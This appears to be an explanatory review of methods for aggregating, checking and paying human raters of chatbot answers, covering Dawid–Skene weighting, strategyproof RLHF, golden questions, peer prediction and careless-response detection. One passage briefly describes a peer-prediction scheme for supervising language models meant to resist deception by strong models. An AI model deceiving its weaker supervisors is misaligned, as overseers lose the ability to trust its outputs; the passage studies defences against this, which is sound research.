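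The Dawid–Skene method works very well against random guessing. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses crowds in which a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. Its result implies that if 100 out of 10,000 raters are experts, a majority vote will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. But the experts always agree with one another, while guessers agree with anyone only half the time, so if everyone labels enough of the same tasks, the Dawid–Skene method can find the experts and make almost no errors.

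This method fails when most raters are careless and share a shortcut. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters always choose the longer answer, the other 40 are careful and right 80 per cent of the time, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. In step 1, the longer answer wins every pair, so in step 2 the length-pickers appear to be 100 per cent accurate. The careful raters choose the longer answer half the time, so they appear to be no better than chance and lose all their weight. Repeating the steps changes nothing. A simple vote would have reached the same verdicts, but at least the company would have seen that many raters disagreed.

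The method amplifies whichever side is ahead at the start, and the length-pickers don't need to be a majority to be ahead. Suppose there are 30 of them, and the other 70 raters are right 70 per cent of the time. When the longer answer is worse, it still wins the first vote slightly more often than not. The length-pickers then appear to be about 80 per cent accurate and the careful raters about 60 per cent, so the length-pickers gain weight and win every pair in the next round. With only ten length-pickers, the first vote is almost always right, and the method correctly gives them almost no weight.

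The underlying problem is that agreement has more than one explanation. If two raters make errors independently at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they agree with probability

1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂

With at least three informative raters, analysts can work out the raters' error rates from how often they agree. But if everyone always agrees, they could all be right or all be wrong, so analysts have to assume that raters are better than chance on average. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) point out that shared errors add another unknown to the equation for every pair of raters. They show how to recover the error rates even if almost half of the raters collude. The rest must number at least two more than half the crowd, make independent errors and be better than chance. If exactly half collude, two opposite accounts of who is reliable can fit the same data. *JABER*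 (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, assigns probabilities to both a correct label and a shared bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive.

Weighting raters by agreement can also fail when everyone is honest. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd with two specialties, in which each rater is 80 per cent accurate within her own specialty and guesses outside it. If most questions are about programming and a few are about medicine, the programmers earn high weights and outvote the doctors on medical questions. A simple majority vote makes fewer errors in this case.

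### Adding a few trusted judgements

The organiser can find out which group of raters is right by judging some items herself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved that this can work even if most raters are unreliable. In its model, raters score items from 0 to 1, and the organiser wants to find the best fraction β of the items. A fraction α of raters are reliable. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

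The reliable raters must make their errors independently. They can be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, but if she thinks one item is much better than another, they must tend to think so too. She assigns items to raters at random and rates her own random sample after everyone else has finished, so nobody can adapt to her choices.

Reliable raters rank items in roughly the same way, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a quarter of the crowd, there can be at most four separate clusters of that size. The organiser compares each cluster's favourites with her own ratings and keeps the cluster that matches best. Two raters seldom score the same item, so the algorithm can't compare them directly and fills in the missing scores by looking for a simple pattern across the whole table of ratings. It also limits how many items can count as each rater's favourites. Otherwise, a spammer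 who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the organiser's own ratings are essential. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but shuffle the items, so that bad items received the scores of good ones. The organiser could not tell from the crowd's ratings alone which group was honest.

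With 99 per cent probability, the items the method selects are on average at most ε worse than the true best. This guarantee requires on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater and ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) from the organiser. Neither number grows with the dataset, as long as the number of raters grows at least as fast as the number of items.

These numbers can still be enormous. Suppose 40 per cent of raters are reliable, and the organiser wants the top tenth of items and will accept an average loss of 0.1. If we ignore the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, she would need about 5,500 ratings of her own and 1.6 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the number required from each rater is probably higher than necessary, so the theorem shows that recovery is possible but doesn't give a realistic estimate of the ratings needed.

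*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) finds the smallest share of reliable raters that could ever be enough when each rater gives yes-or-no verdicts on r random items. If reliable raters are wrong with probability p, their share must exceed 1/(2 − 2p)^r. With ten items per rater and no errors by reliable raters, a share just above 1 in 1,024 is enough. If reliable raters are wrong 30 per cent of the time, the share must be at least 3.5 per cent. The organiser needs only a fixed number of verified answers, however many items there are, but the number of raters must be on the order of the number of items raised to the power r. With 100 items and ten verdicts per rater, that is on the order of 10²⁰ raters, far more people than have ever lived.

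Both results define reliability by what the organiser considers correct. If she also mistakes length for quality, the method will identify raters who share her mistake as reliable.

### Raters who want to steer the result

A rater can also read every answer closely and then lie about which one she prefers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the finished chatbot behaves. In its model, every answer has scores on several known features, such as detail or warmth. Each rater gives each feature a positive or negative weight, and she values an answer at the weighted sum of its scores. She compares n pairs of answers and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but she can use false weights. The developer wants to maximise the average value to all k raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater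 can benefit from using false weights, whatever the others do.

Existing methods fail this test. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that adds up honest reports will choose A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. She can fake this dislike just by choosing the colder of two equally detailed answers, and she can make it look stronger by doing so every time.

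One liar can cause far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each give usefulness a weight of 0.1, while an eleventh gives mentions of a certain product a weight of 1, the highest the method allows. Answer A scores almost 1 for usefulness. Answer B is useless, scores 0.01 for mentioning the product, and is full of emoji, which no rater values. A is worth about 1 to the group and B is worth 0.01. If the eleventh rater pretends to care only about emoji, and B's emoji score is slightly higher than A's usefulness score, B wins. Her lie gains her 0.01 but loses the group about 99 per cent of the value it could have had. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can come as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

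The method in this example estimates each rater's weights separately and adds them up. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices, which gives a lone liar less influence. If ten raters choose at random between answers that differ only in emoji, and an eleventh always picks the one with more, that answer gets six of the 11 choices on average, a score gap of just 0.18. Raters still have an incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to each voter's ranking. A voter can then help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

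Ensuring that raters can't gain by lying can make the results much worse. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, a rule that can select any of three or more options and never rewards a false ballot must always follow the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof RLHF method, one that never rewards false feedback, would run into the same limit. Suppose such a method follows one of ten raters. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other nine, while another answer is worth 1 to each of them and almost 1 to her. The method picks her favourite, for a total value of about 1, when the other answer would have produced about 10. With k raters, the result can be k times worse than the best available.

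Choosing a rater by lottery doesn't improve the worst case. If each rater has a different favourite that nobody else likes, and they all share a second choice, the lottery will never select that second choice, even if each rater values it almost as much as their favourite. The loss would be much smaller if the raters mostly agreed.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, because voting for the one you like less can't help you. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) therefore hold a separate vote on each choice the AI will face. They count only the direction of each vote, so exaggeration gains nothing. The drawback is that a 51 per cent majority with a slight preference can outvote a 49 per cent minority with a strong one.

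### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues split the problem into separate decisions in a different way. They assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently, so each decision is only whether to have more or less of one feature. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of feature weights that best explains her choices. It then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers every median within the margins of error and selects the behaviour with the best worst case.

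Suppose five raters give detail weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5, so both indicate a preference for more detail. If the first rater exaggerates her dislike and reports −100, the average falls to −19.5, but the median stays at 0.5.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. When the developer has to estimate them, a rater can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. This holds only if the pairs she compares cover the full range of the chatbot's possible behavior.

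The chatbot's shortfall from the best result for the group has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, which means eight times as many in total.

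The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as more raters join. This happens when opinions are symmetric, but it can fail when they are lopsided. If 60 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The method would increase the feature, though less of it would be better for the group, and recruiting more people wouldn't change this. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, since a developer can't make answers both as detailed as possible and as short as possible.

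Minimal-effort raters also cause problems, because someone who flips coins looks like a person who gives every feature a weight of zero. Suppose 70 per cent of careful raters want more warmth and 30 per cent want less. Once coin-flippers exceed 28.6 per cent of all raters, those who want more warmth are no longer a majority, and the median falls to about zero. The method then has no basis for changing warmth in either direction. An average would still favour more warmth if both camps felt equally strongly. The median protects against exaggeration better than an average does, but it is more vulnerable to guessing.

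The median also doesn't protect against many raters sharing the same bias. If 70 per cent of careful raters want shorter answers, length-pickers can reverse the result once they exceed the same 28.6 per cent of all raters. A vendor with many accounts could do this deliberately, because strategyproofness covers only one rater changing her answers at a time.

The model also leaves out the effort of reading. Its raters care about how the chatbot behaves and can report their preferences without effort, so the method only has to ensure that they gain nothing by lying. A minimal-effort rater doesn't care how the chatbot behaves, and comparing answers honestly takes her several minutes. Even under a strategyproof method, she would have no reason to read the answers unless something she does care about, such as her pay, depended on it.

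## Theory: payment rules that make honest effort worthwhile

A minimal-effort rater will read the answers if reading pays better than guessing. A company can try to arrange this by mixing golden questions into the work and paying a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Game theorists call this an inspection game: the company checks only part of the work, and the rater decides how well to do it without knowing which part. Careful work is worthwhile if

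bonus × (chance of passing if careful − chance of passing if guessing) ≥ cost of careful work

Suppose a batch of 50 short comparisons includes five golden questions, and a rater must answer four correctly to earn a bonus. Reading each comparison properly takes effort worth 10 cents to the rater, or $5 for the batch. A careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 91.9 per cent chance of passing, while a guesser has an 18.8 per cent chance. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of passing by 73.1 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5/0.731, or about $6.84, to make the effort worthwhile. Any other pass mark would require a larger bonus. If raters needed all five, careful ones would fail more often and the minimum would be $8.94. If they needed only three, half of the guessers would pass and the minimum would be $10.17.

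Raters who skip the reading can sometimes do better than guessing. If the longer answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each golden question, a rater who always picks it will pass 73.7 per cent of the time, and the necessary bonus rises to $27.58.

No bonus can make honest effort worthwhile if raters can recognise the golden questions. A rater who spots all five can read only those, at a cost of 50 cents in effort, and pass as often as someone who reads all 50. Reading the other 45 would cost her another $4.50 and earn her nothing. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) point out in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* that workers can find golden questions by comparing their assignments and seeing which tasks turn up repeatedly. Students who grade each other's homework could easily do this.

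### Checking raters when there is no right answer

Many comparisons of chatbot answers have no right answer, because careful people prefer different things. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could check and pay raters for such comparisons. In its model, the company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses η, the share of comparisons she reads carefully, and flips a coin for the rest. She wants more pay and less effort, and she dislikes having her pay depend on luck.

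The company can check her in two ways. It can have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree, or it can show her some comparisons twice and count how often she repeats her choice. Either way, the chance of a match is

(1 + cη)/2

where c depends on the type of check. For repeated comparisons, c is 1 − δ, and a careful rater contradicts herself with probability δ/2. For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the chances that a careful rater and the expert, respectively, prefer the first answer.

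Checking a rater's answers against an expert's reveals little about how careful she is when opinion is divided. If careful raters and experts both prefer the first answer 70 per cent of the time, a careful rater will match the expert 58 per cent of the time and a coin-flipper 50 per cent. Repeating a comparison separates them better if careful raters contradict themselves only 1 per cent of the time, because coin-flippers do so 50 per cent of the time. By the model's measure of information, one repeat then reveals as much about a rater who is careful 90 per cent of the time as 165 expert checks. If opinion splits 95 to 5 instead, one repeat reveals only as much as about three expert checks.

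Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many expert checks four real preference datasets would require, using AI preference models to estimate how careful people would split between the two responses in each comparison. On three of the datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to identify careless raters fairly reliably. If each rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, enough that the company might as well hire experts to do the comparisons instead.

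The case for repeated comparisons is weaker than these figures suggest. The 1 per cent rate of self-contradiction is an assumption, and Ghafouri and colleagues found plenty of inconsistency among raters who had passed attention checks. The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will never contradict herself, so she will score higher than a careful rater. Repeated comparisons can catch random clicking, but the company needs another check for shared shortcuts like this one.

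### Why more inspection helps less than it should

When a company pays raters a bonus for reaching a fixed pass mark, inspecting more answers lets a rater work closer to that mark and still be confident of passing. Suppose the company inspects 1,000 answers to golden questions and pays the bonus for at least 850 correct ones. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time is almost certain to pass, but she can let her accuracy slip to 87 per cent and still pass about 97 per cent of the time. If raters never adjusted their effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as the company inspected more of their work.

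Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far the company falls short of what it could get if it saw the rater's effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of inspected answers. With linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of inspected answers that pass, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Inspecting 400 answers instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to about 44 per cent of its former size under a bonus and to 25 per cent under linear pay.

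The shortfall exists because raters dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for pay that depends partly on luck. If raters cared only about their average pay and the company could set payments freely, it could reach the ideal result by inspecting one answer and paying enough for a match. That contract would be a poor fit for someone who needs a reliable income, because so much of their pay would depend on one answer.

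### Choosing golden questions for matters of opinion

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove the same slow improvement for a wider class of tests. They also argue that golden questions should have answers that careful people agree on, and should look like the rest of the work so that raters treat them the same way.

Their method selects the comparisons on which a reward model's prediction is closest to certain. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded choices more than 90 per cent of the time in the most certain tenth of comparisons. They recommend using a few dozen to 100 golden questions and suggest that experts could remove unsuitable ones.

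The expert review matters because a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will be most certain when one answer is much longer. Golden questions chosen by that certainty alone would then reward raters for picking the longer answer. They would also mostly be easy, so a rater who passed might still guess on difficult comparisons.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the reward model had selected the golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular answer.

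| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other questions if passed | Accuracy on other questions if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction to choose a particular answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The questions without instructions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better, as the theory predicts. But each condition had only 45 people and the two gaps differ by four points, so the difference could easily be chance. The instructed questions could also confuse attentive people. One included an instruction to choose an answer about how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer answer. The experiment shows how well golden questions sort raters, but because everyone was eligible for a bonus, it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

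### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how her answers compare with other raters' answers, so it needs neither right answers nor experts. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005, reasoning that an informative answer should help predict what other people will say.

The simplest rule pays two raters whenever they agree. If both read carefully and each is right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time. But if both always click "A", they will agree every time and earn more without reading anything.

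Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In its simplest form, their rule works as follows:

1. Give a rater one point if she and a second rater chose the same option on a comparison they both judged.
2. Take another comparison that only she judged and another that only the second rater judged. Subtract one point if both chose "A" or both chose "B".
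3. Repeat this for her other comparisons, add up the points and multiply the total by a fixed sum of money.

Suppose "A" is the better answer half of the time, which the company can ensure by randomising positions. The expected scores per comparison are then:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
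| Both flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One reads carefully and the other flips coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both read carefully and are 80% accurate | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

If careful reading costs 10 cents per comparison, each point has to be worth at least 56 cents. The rule becomes more expensive when one answer is usually right. If raters are looking for violent images and 90 per cent of images are harmless, the score for careful work falls to 0.065, and each point has to be worth at least $1.54.

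Under this rule, careful work is an equilibrium: no rater can gain by changing only her own behaviour. If the second rater is careful, the first earns 0.18 for being careful and nothing for guessing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more, even when they differ in ability and can treat each task differently. But always choosing "A" is also an equilibrium. If everyone else does it, a rater who starts reading still scores zero despite the extra effort.

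They show that a few trusted raters can remove almost all the bad equilibria, as long as every task has some chance of including one. This can require very high pay. Suppose everyone else is clicking "A", and the second rater has a 5 per cent chance of being a trusted person with 80 per cent accuracy. Careful work then scores an average of 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.009, so each point has to be worth $11.11 to cover 10 cents of effort. Once everyone is careful, the average score rises to 0.18, and the company pays each rater $2 per comparison.

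### More than two possible answers

A rule that counts only exact matches can go wrong when raters choose from a scale. If one student gives an essay 4 out of 5, another careful student is more likely than usual to give it a 5, but the rule counts the two grades as a disagreement. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) prove that a direct extension of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule works if one person's answer makes every different answer less likely from a second person. Grades on a large online course platform did not meet this condition.

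Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as a match if careful raters give that pair on the same task more often than by chance. If 4s and 5s tend to go together, a 4 and a 5 on the same task earn a point. The rule then subtracts a point if one rater's answer to one task matches the other rater's answer to a different task, using the same definition of a match.

No strategy pays more than honest work under this rule, and answering without looking always pays less. But some dishonest strategies can pay just as much. If the rule treats 4s and 5s as interchangeable, for example, a student loses nothing by reporting every 4 as a 5. The organiser also has to know which answers tend to occur together, or estimate this from many tasks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, a 2025 paper on stronger guarantees, still treats both rules as standard examples of peer prediction.

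Shnayder and colleagues state two assumptions that limit who such rules can influence. Raters must value each extra dollar equally, which conflicts with the models by Liu and co-authors, where raters dislike risk. Raters must also have no interest in the result. For example, a few cents for an honest review won't sway a friend of the restaurant's owner who wants to bring in customers.

### Agreeing about the wrong thing

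Subtracting chance agreement stops raters from profiting by always giving the same answer. But raters can also base their answers on something that is easy to see and varies from task to task. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who glance at an essay and grade it by its length, formatting or grammatical mistakes.

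Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and length has nothing to do with quality. They agree on every comparison they share, and their choices on unrelated comparisons match half the time. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 points per comparison. Careful raters, who have to read the answers, earn 0.18.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that relies only on raters' reports and is designed without knowing in advance how careful judgements are distributed. If raters agree about a superficial feature exactly as often as they agree about quality, their reports have the same statistical pattern whichever one they use, so any such rule would have to pay the same for both. Noticing the feature takes no effort, unlike judging quality, so all the raters would be better off using the feature.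 The proof shows that such situations exist for every rule of this type, but they won't arise in every task, because some tasks may have no obvious feature on which raters could coordinate.

A simpler option for a company with some trusted evaluators is to check a random share of comparisons, pay a bonus when the rater matches the trusted verdict, and pay a flat fee for everything else. Each rater's best choice then doesn't depend on what other raters do. Suppose the bonus is $1, careful raters match the trusted verdict 80 per cent of the time, and raters who just pick the longer response match it half of the time. If the company checks one comparison in three, careful rating earns an average of 10 cents more per comparison (1/3 × 0.3 × $1), which is enough to cover 10 cents of effort.

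Adding peer prediction on the unchecked comparisons can increase the number of checks the company needs. If a point is worth 56 cents, raters who all choose the longer answer earn 28 cents for each unchecked comparison, while careful raters would break even after the cost of reading. The company then has to check 58 per cent of comparisons before raters are as well off all reading as all choosing by length. For one rater to start reading while the others continue to choose by length, it has to check 65 per cent, because she also gives up the money she earned by agreeing with them.

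Gao and colleagues prove that none of the general-purpose peer prediction rules they examined, when added to spot checks, reduces the number of checks needed to make honest work the best-paid equilibrium. The proof relies on some technical assumptions about the checks and the superficial feature. It also assumes that rewards are free to give, as grades or points on a website are. They had used spot checks and flat rewards in a large university class for three years and reported that the system worked well.

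### Replies to the objection

Shnayder and colleagues accept the objection as a limitation of their model, so the remaining disagreement is about how often raters coordinate on superficial features and how expensive trusted checks are.

Experiments on coordination have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people answered truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same uninformative one.

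With chatbot answers, raters may not need to coordinate. Suppose the longer answer is better 70 per cent of the time. A rater who always chooses it will agree with careful raters 62 per cent of the time and score 0.12. If she reads the answers, she will score 0.18. At 56 cents a point, the difference is worth about 3 cents, but she values the effort of reading at 10 cents. She is therefore better off choosing by length, even if everyone else is careful. To make reading worthwhile for her, the company would have to triple the value of a point to $1.67.

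Dasgupta and Ghosh argued that random checks waste too much effort when done often enough to motivate people. A company can reduce the number of checks by raising the bonus. With a $10 bonus, the company in the spot-check example could check one comparison in 30 instead of one in three and still pay out the same amount in bonuses on average. But a rater's pay would depend much more on luck, and risk-averse raters would want higher pay to make up for it.

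*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction for evaluating and training language models when the available supervisors are weaker than the models. An honest and informative answer should make other models' answers easier to predict, so a model can earn a high score without anyone knowing the right answer. The paper reports that the method resists deception by strong models. Deception is a different danger from the one Gao and colleagues raised, that many participants rely on the same superficial feature. Language models may be prone to the second danger too, since Hossain and colleagues found substantial overlap in the errors of leading models from different companies.

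### Hierarchical checking

A company can also use a few trusted checks to support far more peer checks. De Alfaro and colleagues note that the number of ordinary spot checks has to grow with the number of workers. If each worker needs a 10 per cent chance of being checked, a supervisor has to check about 1,100 out of 11,110 workers.

One proposal arranges the workers in a tree. The supervisor repeats one task from each of ten workers at the top level. Each of those workers shares one task with each of ten workers below her, and so on. Four levels hold 11,110 workers (10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000), and the supervisor still repeats only ten tasks. Everyone does ordinary work, and no worker knows which tasks she shares with whom. A worker pays a penalty if her answer to the shared task differs from that of the person above her.

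The supervisor is accurate, so the top workers have to be accurate too. Workers at the second level can then expect accurate answers from the people above them, so their best choice is also to be accurate, and the same reasoning applies at each level down the tree. If the penalty is large enough, accurate work is the only equilibrium. Choosing answers by some superficial feature can't be an equilibrium, because the top workers would lose money by doing it.

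Being checked by a fallible colleague instead of a perfect supervisor weakens a worker's incentive, so the penalty has to be larger. If ε is the highest error rate the company will accept, the penalty must be 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large, however many levels there are. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 25 per cent more. Workers can differ in ability, as long as they are good enough on average.

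Workers need to know their own level. Otherwise, each of the 11,110 workers has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of facing the supervisor. So if everyone else always gives the same answer, a worker's best choice is to give it too, and all of them will do better than if they worked honestly. Even if workers know their level, someone on the fourth level has to trust that the strangers on the three levels above her have reasoned the same way.

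The method is also designed for tasks with objective answers. Suppose careful raters prefer one chatbot answer by 70 to 30, and the company counts the minority choice as an error. The penalty then has to be 2.5 times as large, and two careful raters will still disagree 42 per cent of the time, so they will often pay it. A second version, for numerical scores, charges a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between two workers' scores. It assumes that workers' biases average out to zero. If most workers overrate long answers, one who shares her superior's bias will pay a smaller penalty than one who corrects for it.

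## Experiments where participants are told to answer carelessly

Peer prediction and similar payment rules are designed to make careful work worthwhile. Survey researchers more often pay everyone, collect the answers and then look for signs of carelessness, such as implausibly short response times. They can't easily tell how well these signs identify careless respondents in ordinary survey data, because nobody knows which respondents were careless.

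Experimenters can test a detector of careless answers by creating carelessness on purpose. They randomly assign participants to answer a questionnaire properly or to rush through it without effort, so they know who was careless and can count how often the detector is right. Computer-generated random answers are easier to produce, but they can make detection look easier than it is. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which detectors did much worse on careless answers from people than on simulated ones.

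### How to score a detector

A detector's AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that it rates a random careless person as more suspicious than a random careful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Suppose a detector rates people who answer faster as more suspicious. Two careless people average 2 and 5 seconds per question, and three careful people average 4, 6 and 8. The careless person is faster in five of the six possible pairs of one careless and one careful person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

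An organiser also has to choose a cut-off for the detector. Flagging everyone who averages less than 5.5 seconds would catch both careless people but also wrongly flag one of the three careful people, a false-positive rate of 33 per cent. A cut-off of 3 seconds would flag no careful people but catch only one of the careless ones. Researchers often compare detectors by setting each cut-off so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of careful people, then measuring the share of careless people it catches.

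### What the detectors look for

Goldammer and colleagues tested 14 indices that an analyst can calculate from ordinary survey data. The simplest is the average time per question. Two others are meant to detect answers that vary too little. One is the length of the longest run of identical answers, and the other measures how spread out a person's answers are.

Three indices measure whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. The first uses pairs of questions that careful people answer alike, such as whether they are talkative and whether they enjoy chatting. The analyst calculates each respondent's correlation across these pairs, which should be high for a careful person and close to zero for someone clicking at random. The second uses pairs of questions with opposite meanings, for which a careful person's correlation should be negative. The third, personal reliability, splits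 the questions about each trait into two halves and checks whether a person who scores high on one half also scores high on the other.

Two more indices compare each person with the rest of the sample. One is the correlation between a person's answers and the average answers. The other, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far someone's answers are from the average, taking into account which answers usually go together. Describing yourself as both very talkative and very quiet raises this distance, even if each answer is common on its own. The remaining six compare answers with a statistical model of the questionnaire. For example, one counts how often a person rejects a popular statement but accepts an unpopular one.

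Besides attention checks, researchers can add trap questions, which are statements that almost nobody can truthfully affirm, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". Failing either kind doesn't prove carelessness. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which some people gave an unexpected answer to such questions even after reading them aloud.

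They also describe what each detector tends to miss. Checks for long runs of identical answers tend to miss random clicking, which rarely produces them. Someone who always clicks "agree" will pass a consistency check unless the questionnaire includes questions with opposite meanings, because her answers to similar questions match. Mahalanobis distance can miss random answers that cluster around the middle of the scale.

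### Five experiments with known careless answers

In the first two experiments by Goldammer and colleagues, 357 and 341 German-speaking conscripts watched a five-minute video in which an actor played a candidate for non-commissioned officer. They then answered 60 questions about his personality. About a third of the conscripts answered carefully, a third were careless on the last third of the questions (partly careless), and a third were careless throughout (fully careless). The experimenters told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught. Each questionnaire included three trap questions.

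Goldammer and colleagues ran the third experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped the main analysis because the instructions did not have the intended effect. This kind of experiment depends on participants following instructions. If people in the careful group rush anyway, a detector that correctly flags them will appear to be wrong.

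The last two experiments each recruited 481 people through Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 98 per cent for their previous work. Participants answered 60 questions about their personalities carefully, then answered the same questions again. In the second round, about a quarter were told to answer partly carelessly, a quarter fully carelessly and the rest carefully again. The experimenters promised the careless groups that they would be paid without penalty. Study 4 included eight trap questions, and Study 5 eight attention checks.

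The table gives AUCs for partly careless answers, then for fully careless answers. "Chance" means the index did not do reliably better than guessing.

| Detector | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap questions or attention checks | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
| Time per question | 0.68 / 0.87 | chance / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
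| Longest run of one answer | chance / 0.64 | chance / chance | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Consistency between similar questions | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.88 |
| All effective indices together | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |

Response time was a good sign of carelessness when people rushed through the whole questionnaire, but a poor one when they rushed through only part of it, because an average doesn't show a change of pace. If someone spends 6 seconds on each of the first 40 questions and 1.5 seconds on each of the last 20, her average is 4.5 seconds, which could also be the average of a careful person who reads fast. Goldammer and colleagues suggest that timing each question separately might work better.

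The Prolific results may overstate how well response time detects careless answers, because they compare people's careless second attempts with their own careful first attempts. Even a careful person would probably answer faster the second time. But this can't fully explain the results, since response time did almost as well with fully careless conscripts, who answered only once.

Long runs of identical answers were among the weakest signs of careless answering throughout. Conscripts who wanted to avoid detection had a reason not to repeat the same answer, but long runs were also a weak sign among Prolific participants, who had no such reason. Consistency checks detected careless answering well in every condition. For a set of three indices, Goldammer and colleagues recommend personal reliability, Mahalanobis distance and the number of times a participant accepts an unpopular statement after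 rejecting a popular one.

The perfect scores in the bottom row probably overstate how well the combined indices work. The researchers used their knowledge of who was careless to set the weight of each index, then tested the combination on the same people. With about a dozen indices and only 118 partly careless people in Study 4, the weights could easily fit quirks of that group. An organiser running an ordinary survey doesn't know who was careless, so she would have to borrow weights from an experiment, and they might not suit her respondents.

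### Why trap questions failed in one study and worked in another

Trap questions were the best single detector in Study 4. In Study 2, they caught only 12 per cent of partly careless conscripts at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of careful ones. All the effective indices together caught 51 per cent of the partly careless conscripts.

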